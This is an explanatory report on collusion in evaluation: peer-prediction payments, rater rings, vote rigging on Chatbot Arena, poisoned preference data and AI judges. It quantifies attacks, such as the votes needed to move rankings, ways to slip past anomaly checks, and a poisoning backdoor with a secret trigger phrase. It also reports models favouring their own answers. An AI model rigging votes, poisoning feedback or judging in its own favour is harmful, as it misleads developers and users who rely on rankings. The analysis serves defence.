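Real raters also notice more than they can report. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models raters who have a finely graded impression of quality but can report only one of two verdicts, so each must choose a cut-off above which to report the higher one. For several well-known payment rules, most of the equilibria in the simpler theory disappear. An organiser might want raters to call an answer good only if it deserves at least seven out of ten, but find that they would all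 gain by moving to another cut-off. The paper proposes a rule under which more cut-offs are stable.

### What a ring's members can do together

In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) designed the type of payment rule that Gao and colleagues tested. They distinguish rings by whether all the raters or only some belong, whether members can follow different strategies, and whether members can pay one another.

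Raters can easily coordinate on a single strategy, since someone could anonymously post instructions online for everyone to say "good". To assign different strategies to different raters, someone has to know who is in the ring. Side payments are awkward when the sums are small, but one person with several accounts doesn't need them because that person receives all the money.

| Who colludes | Same strategy, no side payments | Different strategies, no side payments | Different strategies and side payments |
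|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | With at least four raters, honesty can be the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same fixed strategy | Dishonest equilibria always exist, but the organiser can ensure that none is better for everyone | No payment rule works |
| Some raters, with the rest honest | The organiser could prevent dishonest equilibria in all the simulated cases | Honesty can be each member's best choice whatever the other members do, but only if at most half the raters collude | One honest outsider can be enough, but the payments may be very high |

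These results assume that raters in a ring without side payments agree on their strategies before they see the item. The organiser must also know how many raters might collude and how raters' judgements relate to one another.

Jurca and Faltings simulated 5,000 random cases with 5 to 25 raters to find out what protection against collusion would cost. When colluders could not make side payments, resisting them added little to the cost as long as they made up less than a third of the raters. Beyond that, the cost rose steeply. When one person controlled several accounts, the steep rise came when those accounts made up about half of the raters.

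### Why comparing notes defeats any payment rule

Suppose Ann and five other raters examine an answer and tell one another what they think before they report. Three of the others think the answer is good, two think it is bad, and all five will report honestly. The organiser wants a strict payment rule, under which Ann always earns more by being honest than by lying.

1. If Ann thinks the answer is good, "good" must pay her more than "bad" when three colleagues say "good" and two say "bad".
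2. If Ann thinks it is bad, "bad" must pay her more than "good" when three colleagues say "good" and two say "bad".
3. The organiser sees only the reports. Ann's colleagues give the same reports in both cases, so each of her two possible reports pays the same in both.
4. "Good" cannot pay both more and less than "bad", so no such rule exists.

The argument holds for any number of colleagues and any split between them. The best the organiser can do is pay Ann the same for either report, which gives her no reason to lie or to be honest. Peer prediction normally works because Ann's own opinion helps her guess what others will report, but here she already knows their reports.

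This is also why one honest outsider can be enough to control a person who owns all the other accounts. The owner knows what every account has seen but still has to guess the outsider's report, and the organiser can reward a good guess. A spot check by a trusted judge also gives raters something to guess.

### The largest ring that honesty can withstand

Most rings include only some of the raters. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, work out how large a ring must be before its members can gain by leaving an honest equilibrium. They assume that members agree on a plan in advance but do not share their judgements of an item.

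They define two kinds of equilibrium, which differ in how cautious colluding raters are. In an ex-ante Bayesian $k$-strong equilibrium, no group of up to $k$ raters has a plan that raises at least one member's average pay without lowering another's, where the average is calculated before members see the item. In a Bayesian $k$-strong equilibrium, members compare their expected pay after each judgement they might reach. They reject a plan if any member would expect to lose after even one of these judgements, even if that member would gain on average.

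Han and colleagues apply both definitions to Miller and colleagues' rule, with each rater's pay averaged over comparisons with all the other raters. In their example there are 100 raters and two possible reports, which could be "good" and "bad". A rater thinks an item is good two thirds of the time. Raters who think it is good expect 80% of the others to agree, and those who think it is bad expect 60% to agree. The organiser uses a proper scoring rule called the Brier score, which gives these payments for each comparison:

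| Own report | Other rater says "good" | Other rater says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Bad | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If everyone is honest, each rater earns 0.627 on average. Members of a ring who always say "good" earn 0.92 when compared with one another, but only 0.52 on average when compared with honest raters. The ring therefore profits only if its members are compared with one another often enough.

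To find the threshold, let $L$ be what a member who thinks the item is bad loses by saying "good" when compared with an honest rater:

$$L = 0.4 \times (0.28 - 0.92) + 0.6 \times (0.68 + 0.28) = 0.32$$

Let $D$ be how much more a rater who says "good" earns when the other rater says "good" instead of "bad". Here it is 0.92 + 0.28 = 1.2. With $n$ raters, the largest ring that cannot raise its average pay is

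$$k = \left\lfloor (n-1)\,\frac{L}{D} \right\rfloor + 1 = \lfloor 26.4 \rfloor + 1 = 27$$

The brackets mean rounding down. A ring of 28 would therefore gain, though only slightly, with an average of 0.629 per member.

For cautious members, the threshold also depends on $q$, the chance that another rater agrees with someone who thinks the item is bad, which is 0.6 here. If the pool is large enough, the largest safe ring is

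$$k = \left\lceil (n-1)\,\frac{L}{q\,D} \right\rceil = \left\lceil 99 \times \frac{0.32}{0.6 \times 1.2} \right\rceil = 44$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A ring of 40 shows the difference between the two definitions. Its members would earn about 0.68 on average, more than if everyone were honest. But a member who thought the item was bad would expect only 0.48, compared with 0.52 under universal honesty, so a cautious member would refuse to join.

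The organiser has to repeat both calculations for a ring that always says "bad" and use the lower result. In this example such a ring would have to be much larger, because "bad" is the rarer judgement. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic rule raises the average-pay threshold only from 27 to 28.

Both thresholds grow roughly in proportion to the pool. If the organiser compared just 12 specialists only with one another, a ring of four could raise its average pay. According to Han and colleagues, *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, by Shnayder and Parkes, also found that collusion benefited only rings above a minimum size, in an earlier simulation based on three million student assessments from the course website edX.

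A profitable ring can still give its members a reason to defect. Suppose Ann belongs to a ring of 28 whose other members always say "good", and she thinks an item is bad. She would earn about 0.40 by saying "good" too and 0.45 by secretly being honest. Rings of 28 to 33 all have this problem. In a ring of 34, Ann earns the same either way, and in larger rings she earns more by following the plan, so those rings need no trust or punishment to survive.

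The thresholds don't apply to members who share their judgements. Suppose Ann thinks an item is good, Bob thinks it is bad, and they discuss it. They now share an estimate of how likely another rater is to say "good". Under the payments above, "good" pays better if that estimate is over 60%, and "bad" pays better if it is under. Ann and Bob should therefore give the same report, so one of them will misreport. Han and colleagues show that in a large pool, even a pair can break the honest equilibrium this way. Ann and Bob may mean no harm, and their joint opinion may be better than either one's own, but the organiser will mistake it for two independent opinions.

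Some rings lie to change the result rather than to earn more, and for them there may be no fixed size at which lying becomes worthwhile. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) analyses a payment rule for sensors that report numbers. If some of the reporters add the same amount to their estimates, they always lose pay, but the loss shrinks as the ring grows and disappears only when everyone joins. The size at which a ring becomes a threat therefore depends on how much its members would gain from a false result.

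### Why strangers cannot easily trade favours

Raters who trade favours have to trust someone else to act later, unlike members of a ring that always says "good", who act together. Xing and Brian found public posts in which researchers invited strangers to bid on one another's conference papers and exchange high scores. In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, they ask how reviewers who meet online could trust each other to return the favour.

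Suppose Ann and Bob meet through such a post, and each is assigned the other's paper. An author who receives a generous review gains 10 points. The reviewer loses 2 points by writing one, because making it convincing takes effort and the conference might punish the reviewer. If Bob writes Ann a generous review, she gets 10 if she reviews his paper honestly and 8 if she writes a generous review in return. If he doesn't, she gets 0 for honesty and −2 for generosity. In both cases, she does better by reviewing honestly.

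Xing and Brian trace the consequences backwards from this last step, a method called backward induction.

1. When they write their reviews, Ann and Bob are both better off being honest.
2. Since each expects an honest review, neither has a reason to use up a bid on the other's paper.
3. Since no useful bids will follow, neither has a reason to reveal which paper is theirs. The other person could be gathering evidence to report them.
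4. Since nobody will reveal a paper, posting the invitation costs time and risks punishment for nothing.

The arrangement therefore never starts. Making a generous review worth 1,000 instead of 10 would not help, because Ann's reward depends on what Bob writes and not on what she writes.

Yet people do post these invitations. Xing and Brian attribute this to repeated contact. Authors see the reviews of their papers, so they learn whether a partner kept the bargain. Major conferences have deadlines every few months, so the partners can meet again. Members of the online groups also remember who returned favours and can expose those who did not.

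Suppose each partner stops cooperating for good once the other lets them down. Let $b$ be the value of a generous review, $c$ the cost of writing one, $c_b$ the cost of a bid, and $\rho$ the chance that a bid leads to the assignment. In each round, a partner gains $\rho b$ on average and pays $\rho c + c_b$. Someone who cheats avoids the cost once but loses all future gains. Cooperation can last if

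$$\delta \ge \frac{c}{b} + \frac{c_b}{\rho b}$$

where $\delta$ is how much a partner values the next round compared with this one, allowing for the chance that the partnership will end. With the numbers above, a bid cost of 0.5 and a 50% chance of assignment, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.3. Someone who expects to meet the same partner at most future conferences could easily reach that.

AI can make collusion easier to sustain because it reduces the effort of writing a convincing review. In Xing and Brian's simulated population, 68% of people could sustain collusion when writing reviews by hand, and 92% could with help from a language model.

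Random assignment makes it harder for partners to police each other. Ann can see Bob's review of her paper, but if he was not assigned to it, she cannot tell whether he was unlucky or never bid. She could drop him after several misses in a row. In Xing and Brian's simulation of the most effective strategy, a bid led to the assignment 67% of the time. Ann could then drop Bob after three to five misses, which would stop him cheating and seldom cause her to drop a faithful partner. With partly random assignment, the figure fell to 31%. Ann would then have to allow seven misses to be fair to a faithful partner, but allowing more than five would let Bob gain by not bidding.

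The theorem about one-off exchanges assumes that people care only about these gains and losses, but some people keep promises to strangers anyway. In the dice experiment by Li and colleagues, people seemed to return some generosity to a partner they would never meet again. Xing and Brian also had to guess how much reviewers value acceptance and how heavily conferences punish collusion, so their model is more useful for explaining what sustains a partnership than for predicting how many will form.

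### Anonymous platforms and workers' chat groups

An anonymous annotation platform makes it hard to trade favours, because repeated contact does not help raters who cannot recognise each other.

Anonymity offers less protection against raters who all give the same report. They don't have to know who else is involved, and once enough of them have joined, each earns more by giving that report too. If they can see others' reports, they may not even have to communicate, as the Halloween game showed. A platform can at least hide raters' reports from one another.

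Workers on anonymous platforms often know one another from elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers constantly talked on outside forums and reviewed the people who hired them. To prevent workers from discussing the game, the researchers monitored the forums and made their presence known. They also let each worker play only once, which a firm with a permanent staff of annotators cannot do.

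A chat group is most dangerous if its members can tell when they are rating the same item. In the example with 100 raters, a ring that lied about every item needed 28 members to gain. But suppose the organiser collects only two ratings per answer and pays the raters based on how their ratings compare. If Ann and Bob discover in a chat that they are rating the same answer, they can both say "good" and earn 0.92 each. They can rate everything else honestly, so a ring of two is enough to gain.

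An organiser can make this harder by giving raters their items in different orders and requiring a report soon after each item appears. Han and colleagues give the example of a 30-second limit, but that would be too short for reading long answers.

If the organiser knows which annotators share an office or a group chat, it can avoid comparing them with one another when setting pay. In the example, ring members who always said "good" would then earn 0.52, however large the ring, instead of the 0.627 they could earn by being honest. This works only if the annotators they are compared with are honest, and it would not uncover a private chat between workers who live in different countries and have never worked on the same team.

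## How many dishonest votes change a model ranking or a trained model

A ring of Arena voters earns no pay for its votes, so it succeeds only if it changes the ranking. In simulations, this took from three to several thousand votes, depending mainly on what the researchers assumed a dishonest voter knows and can do.

### Three simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, treated about 55,000 public votes on 64 models as honest, then replaced some of them. When they replaced 10% with random choices, as bored visitors might make, one of their three test models rose five places and another fell five. When they instead used deliberate votes for a test model, the three models rose from 21st to 17th, from 36th to 29th and from 39th to 28th.

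A voter can help a model directly only when that model appears in the comparison. The three test models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, so making 10% of votes dishonest yields fewer than 600 useful votes for all three combined.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a study done with the help of Arena's developers, used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attack. The attacker recognised one chosen model 95% of the time and voted for or against it whenever it seemed to appear. The attacker needed 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model to first. Raising the lowest-ranked model four places took 381 votes, because it had fewer honest votes to outweigh.

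With 129 models on the leaderboard, a given model appears in only about 1.6% of comparisons if the site draws models evenly, so the attacker had to go through about 45,000 comparisons to cast the 696 votes.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who tries to promote one model by voting in every comparison, including those between two other models. They report that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's rank. In their main tests, which used 20,000 votes, this method raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only for that model.

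The two studies give similar results if only votes on comparisons that include the chosen model are counted. Min and colleagues count all 20,000 comparisons as votes, but only about 310 would have included that model. A gain of four places from about 310 such votes is close to the other study's figure of 381.

Min and colleagues' main result also assumes the attacker always knows which models are being compared. When they hid the names in half the comparisons, the gain fell to between four and six places. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, they trained a classifier to recognise the models from their answers. The attacker gained about five places with access to all past votes, and about three with only the published scores.

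### How a vote can move a model that does not appear

In a Bradley-Terry fit, each model's score depends partly on the strength of its opponents, so a vote that changes one model's score also affects the scores of models that have been compared with it.

Suppose Ann wants model A to overtake model B. Voters have compared A only with C, choosing A in 60 of 100 votes, and B only with D, choosing B in 64 of 100. They have also compared C with D 100 times and split evenly. The fit puts B about 30 points ahead of A.

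Ann now votes for C over D ten times, which makes the record between them 60 to 50. A's wins over C now count as wins over a stronger model, while B's wins over D count for less. The new difference between A and B is

$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{60}{40} + \ln\frac{60}{50} - \ln\frac{64}{36} \approx 0.01$$

or about 2 points in A's favour, although neither A nor B appeared in any of Ann's comparisons.

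On a real leaderboard, most models have been compared with many others, so ten such votes would matter much less. But the effect adds up over thousands of votes. In Min and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who was never shown the chosen model could still raise it by five or six places.

### Why three votes can be enough

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched 57,477 past votes for the most influential changes. They could change the top model by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena votes could also change the top model.

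These researchers chose which votes to change after the votes were cast. A ring can't reverse or delete other people's votes, or choose which models the site shows. The figures mainly show how nearly tied the leading models were. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the model that moved up had to lead by more than the margins of error, and this took about 13 times as many changes on average.

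Rankings from MT-bench, a set of carefully written questions with expert raters, were much harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to reverse 46 of its 3,355 votes, or 1.4%, to replace the top model. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions are the likely reason. They also found that rankings are more sensitive when scores are close, so larger gaps between the models may also have made the MT-bench rankings harder to change.

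### What a ring would need in 2026

In the newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues added up to 10,000 false votes to about 100,000 real ones on 55 models. Some models rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 rose by more than ten. Many could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes. The models that moved most easily were generally those just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores.

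| Study | Past votes | What the dishonest voter could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 55,000 | Recognise one model | 10% of votes raised models 4–11 places |
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 1.7 million | Recognise one model 95% of the time | 696 votes moved a model from second to first |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | Recognise every model | 20,000 votes raised models about 10 places |
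| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Recognise every model | Up to 10,000 votes raised models as many as 20 places |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 57,477 | Reverse any past vote | 3 votes changed the top model |

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the arena. At that rate, the 2,000 false votes in their data would correspond to about 185,000 on Arena's text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026.

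That figure could make the top of the ranking seem more secure than it is, because new models have few votes. On 22 November, the leader was 7 points ahead of the runner-up and had 4,262 votes. If it had won about half its comparisons, roughly 90 added dishonest votes against it would have erased its lead. Raising the runner-up by 7 points would have taken about 560 dishonest votes for it, because it had 27,193 votes.

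Casting the 90 votes would take about 13,500 comparisons if the site chose evenly among 300 models, but only 900 if it showed the new leader in every tenth comparison. According to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena adjusts how it selects models, for example by showing new and leading ones more often. This makes their scores more precise sooner but also gives dishonest voters more chances to vote on them.

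This estimate assumes that the ring always recognises the leader, that Arena counts all the false votes, and that no honest votes arrive in the meantime. The leader's margin of error was larger than its lead, so a careful reader would have treated the two models as nearly tied. Their order might still matter to someone betting on which model ranks first.

### What the defences add to the cost

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the cost of an attack has three parts. If the attacker needs $N$ actions and the site allows $m$ per account, the total is

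$$\lceil N/m \rceil \times \text{cost per account} + N \times \text{cost per action} + \text{cost of recognising the model}$$

If there are no defences, the attacker needs only one account, and each action costs almost nothing. The study estimated the total cost at about $440, nearly all of it for building a tool to recognise the model.

Arena already discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name, so attackers had to recognise models in less obvious ways. It also limited how often people could vote, which forced attackers to use more accounts, and used bot checks to make voting harder to automate. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues still got a script past these checks, casting only "tie" votes to avoid affecting the ranking.

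According to the published version of *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the developers were adding logins and another bot check. Accounts linked to a phone number or email address cost more to create in bulk, so an attack that one person could have carried out alone might require a ring. But a ring of only 15 verified people could make 45,000 comparisons in a month if each could make 100 a day.

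The study also suggested ignoring previously used questions. It estimated that the attacker would then pay about $2.20 per action to prepare a new question and learn how the models answer it. At that price, moving the second-placed model to first would cost about $99,000 if every comparison needed a new question, or about $1,500 if only the 696 votes did. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier also recognised most answers to questions it had not seen in training.

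Arena also looks for visitors whose votes differ from the usual pattern. This catches crude attacks, but attackers can escape detection by voting like everyone else when their target model is absent. One remedy is to publish slightly altered scores, so that anyone who imitates the public ranking copies its errors. This also makes the leaderboard less accurate for honest readers.

Min and colleagues tried discarding votes in which a much weaker model won. This reduced the attacker's gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. This filter would also discard sincere votes for a weaker model that gave the better answer, which could make the leading models look stronger than they are.

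None of these checks would stop a ring that votes honestly but asks atypical questions. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 33rd to 18th by adding comparisons from the real data with questions in Hungarian, a language the model handled relatively well. Arena could reduce this effect by giving each group of questions a fixed weight, but a ring could choose a less obvious category than language.

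Developers can also shift a ranking by submitting models instead of votes. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model raised another model by as many as 15 places. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain to eight places, although the average gain rose slightly.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strong Arena's defences are in 2026. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, promised in its policy to publish its method for identifying anomalous users. In the April 2026 policy, Arena promises open ranking code and a fraction of the data but does not mention that method. Keeping the method secret may be sensible, since a published test is easier to evade. Arena also offers visitors an account on its home page but does not state there whether they need one to vote.

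### Whether anyone has rigged the votes

No one has publicly confirmed a case of voters rigging Arena. In early 2025, its operators said in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that they knew of no attempts. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the simulations show that a careful attacker could be hard to detect.

At least one person, an anonymous bettor on an online forum, has claimed to have used a script to vote on the site and profited from bets on the ranking. The operators replied that their defences would stop such an attack, and the post was later removed. Neither statement shows whether the votes counted.

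Bettors still have a motive. DeFi Rate describes two markets for December 2026, on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket, that depend on Arena's text leaderboard. Both use the ranking on 31 December, at times two hours apart, so a bettor would need to change it only briefly and could wait to see whether the race was close enough to be worth the effort. Arena could make this harder by checking new votes before they affect the ranking.

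The best-documented case of gaming involved a developer's choice of model, and the voters may all have been honest. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to voters. It came second, but users found that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Arena now requires developers who preview a model to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release.

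### False labels in training data

False votes can also affect training. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have used data from open voting platforms to train and test reward models. The damage depends more on which labels are false than on how many are.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, and raters prefer the better answer in 80% of them. If a ring reverses 5,000 labels (5%) at random, the figure falls to 77%. The reward model's scores will separate good answers from bad ones less sharply, but the good ones should still score higher.

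Suppose only 200 of the comparisons concern drug doses, and raters chose the cautious answer in 160 of them. A ring that reversed 61 of those choices would change only 0.06% of the data but create a majority of 101 to 99 for the reckless answer. The reward model might still favour caution because of what it learned from other medical questions, so this example doesn't show how the trained model would behave.

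Experiments also suggest that a small share of false labels can matter when the labels have a narrow target. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr mislabelled comparisons so that a secret phrase would make a model give harmful answers. Mislabelling about 0.5% of the data was enough to make the reward model much worse at recognising harmful answers when the phrase appeared, but changing the final model took about 5%. One likely reason is that a flaw in the reward model affects the final model only if the questions used in the next stage of training trigger it.

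Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, which removes this obstacle. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan et al., 2024) found that 0.5% of the comparisons could then be enough if the attacker chose the most influential ones.

A small ring could supply 5% of the labels in a small pool. OpenAI's early project had about 40 contractors, so two of them would have supplied about 5% of the labels if all had done equal work. Their disagreements with colleagues would not have stood out, because honest contractors disagreed about 27% of the time. But they could not have chosen which comparisons they received, so they might have seen few on the topic they wanted to influence. Among a million comparisons by ordinary users, a ring would need 50,000 false labels to reach 5%.

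Taking a median across labellers would limit such a ring's influence only on topics that enough other people had rated. A developer could therefore concentrate spot checks on rare topics where a wrong answer would be dangerous. In the drug-dose example, experts could check all 200 comparisons with less effort than checking 1% of the whole dataset.

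## Whether AI raters favour each other or err together

AI judges can make the same errors without coordinating, and they might favour themselves or other models even if nobody has given them a reason to. A developer might hope to avoid collusion by using them instead of people, because they earn no pay and have no workmates to return favours to, but these problems could remain.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

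Averaging several judges' scores helps because their errors partly cancel out, but errors that all the judges share remain. Let $r$ be the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's errors give no clue to the other's, and 1 if the two always err in step. If each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same $r$, the error of their average has variance

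$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)r)}{n}$$

The average of $m$ independent judges would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of $r = 0.5$ are worth only 1.8 independent ones. A hundred would be worth 1.98, and no panel with this correlation could exceed 2. If $r$ were 0.1, nine judges would be worth 5.

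The formula is for average scores, but shared errors make majority votes less accurate in a similar way. Suppose nine judges each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. Now suppose that on half the comparisons, all nine follow the same cue and give the same verdict, which is still right 80% of the time. Then $r$ is 0.5, and the majority is right only 89% of the time, slightly less often than a majority of three independent judges.

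The panel that shares a cue would also look more reliable, because any two of its members would agree on 84% of comparisons, while two independent judges would agree on 68%. An organiser who took agreement as a sign of quality would choose the worse panel.

### How much current models' errors overlap

Measuring $r$ directly requires answers of known quality. Researchers more often report how closely judges' scores agree, but some of that agreement is legitimate, because competent judges should all prefer good answers.

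In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models from nine developers grade one another in January 2026. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and scored every answer from 1 to 10. The correlation between two judges' scores averaged 0.61.

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and quality accounts for a share $v$ of the variation in a judge's scores. Two judges' scores then have a correlation of

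$$v + (1 - v)\,r$$

A correlation of 0.61 between judges' scores could mean that quality accounts for 61% of the variation and the judges share no errors. It could also mean that quality accounts for 40% and the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.35.

A human check makes a rough estimate possible. One of the researchers rated 540 of the answers, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score from the eleven other models. If the ratings measured true quality exactly, then

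$$0.52 = \sqrt{\frac{v}{0.61 + 0.39/11}}$$

This gives a $v$ of about 0.17 and an $r$ of about 0.53, so the eleven judges would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. The researcher must also have made errors, which make the models' shared error look larger than it is. If the researcher's ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, $r$ would be about 0.46 and the panel would be equivalent to about 2 independent judges. The estimate depends on one person's ratings of answers to 45 questions, but it suggests that using models from nine developers did not make their errors independent.

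The models also wrote similar questions. Six models wrote the same puzzle about machines making widgets, and five asked for the capital of Australia. Merging the duplicates left only 346 different tasks. In the human check, eleven answers accepted a false premise about a conference. A panel of judges drawn from the same models might have accepted it too.

The panel still ranked models well. On 264 questions about common misconceptions, the correlation between the models' average scores from their peers and their accuracy was 0.90. This is compatible with a high $r$, because errors about single answers partly cancel out over hundreds of questions. Shared errors matter more when a developer uses the panel to label training data than on a leaderboard, because the developer relies on each verdict.

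### Workers who copy the same model

Human raters can pick up an AI model's errors if they ask it for their answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a study in which as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise texts. Software that detects machine-written prose cannot help when workers only choose between two options.

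Workers who consult the same model will agree as often as members of a ring, even if they have never met. In the earlier payment example, the first answer is better 60% of the time and honest raters are right 80% of the time. Suppose some workers copy a model that is right 70% of the time. Under the rule that subtracts chance agreement, two honest raters earn about 0.17 points per comparison and two copiers earn about 0.50.

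Zhang and colleagues remove this reward by adapting Correlated Agreement, which extends that rule to any number of possible reports. Their method works because the organiser can also query a model.

1. The organiser has a model label the items, or a sample of them.
2. The organiser sorts the items into groups according to the model's label.
3. The organiser applies Correlated Agreement within each group, so the penalty for chance agreement comes from items with the same label.

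Copiers say "first" for every item in the group that the model labelled "first". Two copiers agree as often on different items as on the same item, so they earn 0. A copier paired with an honest rater also earns 0 on average. Two honest raters still earn about 0.15 points, because they both notice some of the same things about the answers that the model missed.

An organiser could treat other cues in the same way, but only those they have thought of. For example, sorting comparisons by which answer is longer would remove the reward for always choosing the longer one.

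Honest raters earn less as the model improves. If the model were right 95% of the time, their reward in the example would fall to about 0.03 points, too little to distinguish from chance without very many comparisons.

The method can also fail if workers copy labels from a model other than the organiser's. If two workers copy the same labels from a model that agrees with the organiser's on 80% of items in each group, their labels would always match on the same item but only 68% of the time on different items. They would earn 0.32 points, about twice as much as honest raters.

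Zhang and colleagues examined this problem with five models, including GPT-4, and two sets of human labels. When the copied model differed from the organiser's, its labels often still had much in common with human labels after the sorting. When the two were the same model, some overlap remained because a model can answer differently each time, but two human labellers had more in common with each other than either had with the model.

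That is enough to protect against simple cheating, in which workers copy or guess on some items and do the rest honestly. It does not rule out subtler strategies. For example, a worker could judge each comment honestly, get a model's label as well, and report the comment as toxic if either label was toxic.

To test detection, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the human labellers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. One dataset contained 3,459 social media comments that workers had checked for hateful, offensive or toxic language. The other contained 10,461 comparisons between two models' answers. The table shows how often an honest labeller outscored a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

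| Labelling task | Plain agreement | Chance agreement subtracted | Items also sorted by the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Sorting made little difference for comments but a large one for preferences, which developers use to train reward models. In the worst tenth of the preference trials, the older rule scored 0.43 or less, so it tended to rank cheats above honest labellers. With sorting, the equivalent cutoff was 0.77. In nearly every case, the organiser could do better than the older rule with model labels for only half the items.

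These results are for cheats who copied the same model as the organiser. They also depend on the assumption that all the original labellers were honest, although some may have cheated. The tested models are several generations old, and today's models may predict human preferences better, in which case there would be less to reward honest workers for.

### Whether models favour themselves

In Agents-as-Peers, most models gave their own answers higher scores than the other models did, even when the researchers hid the names and shuffled the answers. A few showed no gap or scored their own answers lower. The models that favoured their own answers may have recognised their own style, or simply liked answers written the way they would write them.

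Some of the gap in self-ratings may be leniency rather than favouritism. If a judge gives its own answers 9 where other judges give them 8, but also scores everyone else's answers a point higher than other judges do, it isn't favouring itself. Subtracting the gap for other models' answers from the gap for its own would separate leniency from favouritism. Margalit and colleagues report how lenient each judge was to the other models, but they don't adjust the gap in self-ratings for it.

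The ranking excluded self-ratings, which is easy to do and sensible. On the questions about misconceptions, the scores models gave themselves had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, compared with 0.90 for the scores they received from others.

Leaving out self-ratings gives harsh judges a small advantage, because they lower every model's average except their own. With eleven judges per answer, a judge who takes a point off everyone lowers each rival's average by 0.09. Higher-ranked models tended to be harsher judges, and this advantage may explain a little of that. After the researchers corrected for harshness, no model moved more than two places and the top five stayed in the same order.

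Showing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Raters therefore seem to respond to each model's reputation, and the results don't show a general tendency for AI models to favour one another. The order of the answers may also have affected scores. The model listed first in the fixed order scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the researchers shuffled the answers. The same model always came first in that order, so the difference might have been larger or smaller for another model.

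These judges were not told to win. Margalit and colleagues suggest partition rules or peer prediction for models trained to do well in such a ranking.

### When judges see what others think

People often let AI models discuss a question before one of them gives a final answer. Reading the discussion may help a judge understand the answer better, but it may also sway the judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on the judge.

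The researchers took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. A model answered each question, read the views of six named people, and then answered again. The researchers invented the six people and could make all, half or none of them right. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six views and once with them. The answer was identical both times, so any consistent change in the rating had to come from the judge.

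The views affected the answers. On the questions about misconceptions, a text classifier put the models' average support for a particular false claim at 14% without any views, 33% when all six people made the claim, and 9% when all six were right. If judges behave the same way, letting them confer would spread mistakes more effectively than it corrected them, and so raise $r$.

The views also affected the judges, but in opposite directions. On the same questions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when it saw that all six people were right and lower ratings when it saw that all were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse. This may be a contrast effect, since a mediocre answer may look better beside six bad ones, but the study did not test this.

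Averaging over such judges could hide the problem, because their shifts would partly cancel out. A developer who used only one judge could reach a different conclusion about a system depending on the judge and whether it had read the discussion. Guerra and colleagues suggest having judges rate the answer before seeing the discussion, then read the discussion and report whether it changes their rating.

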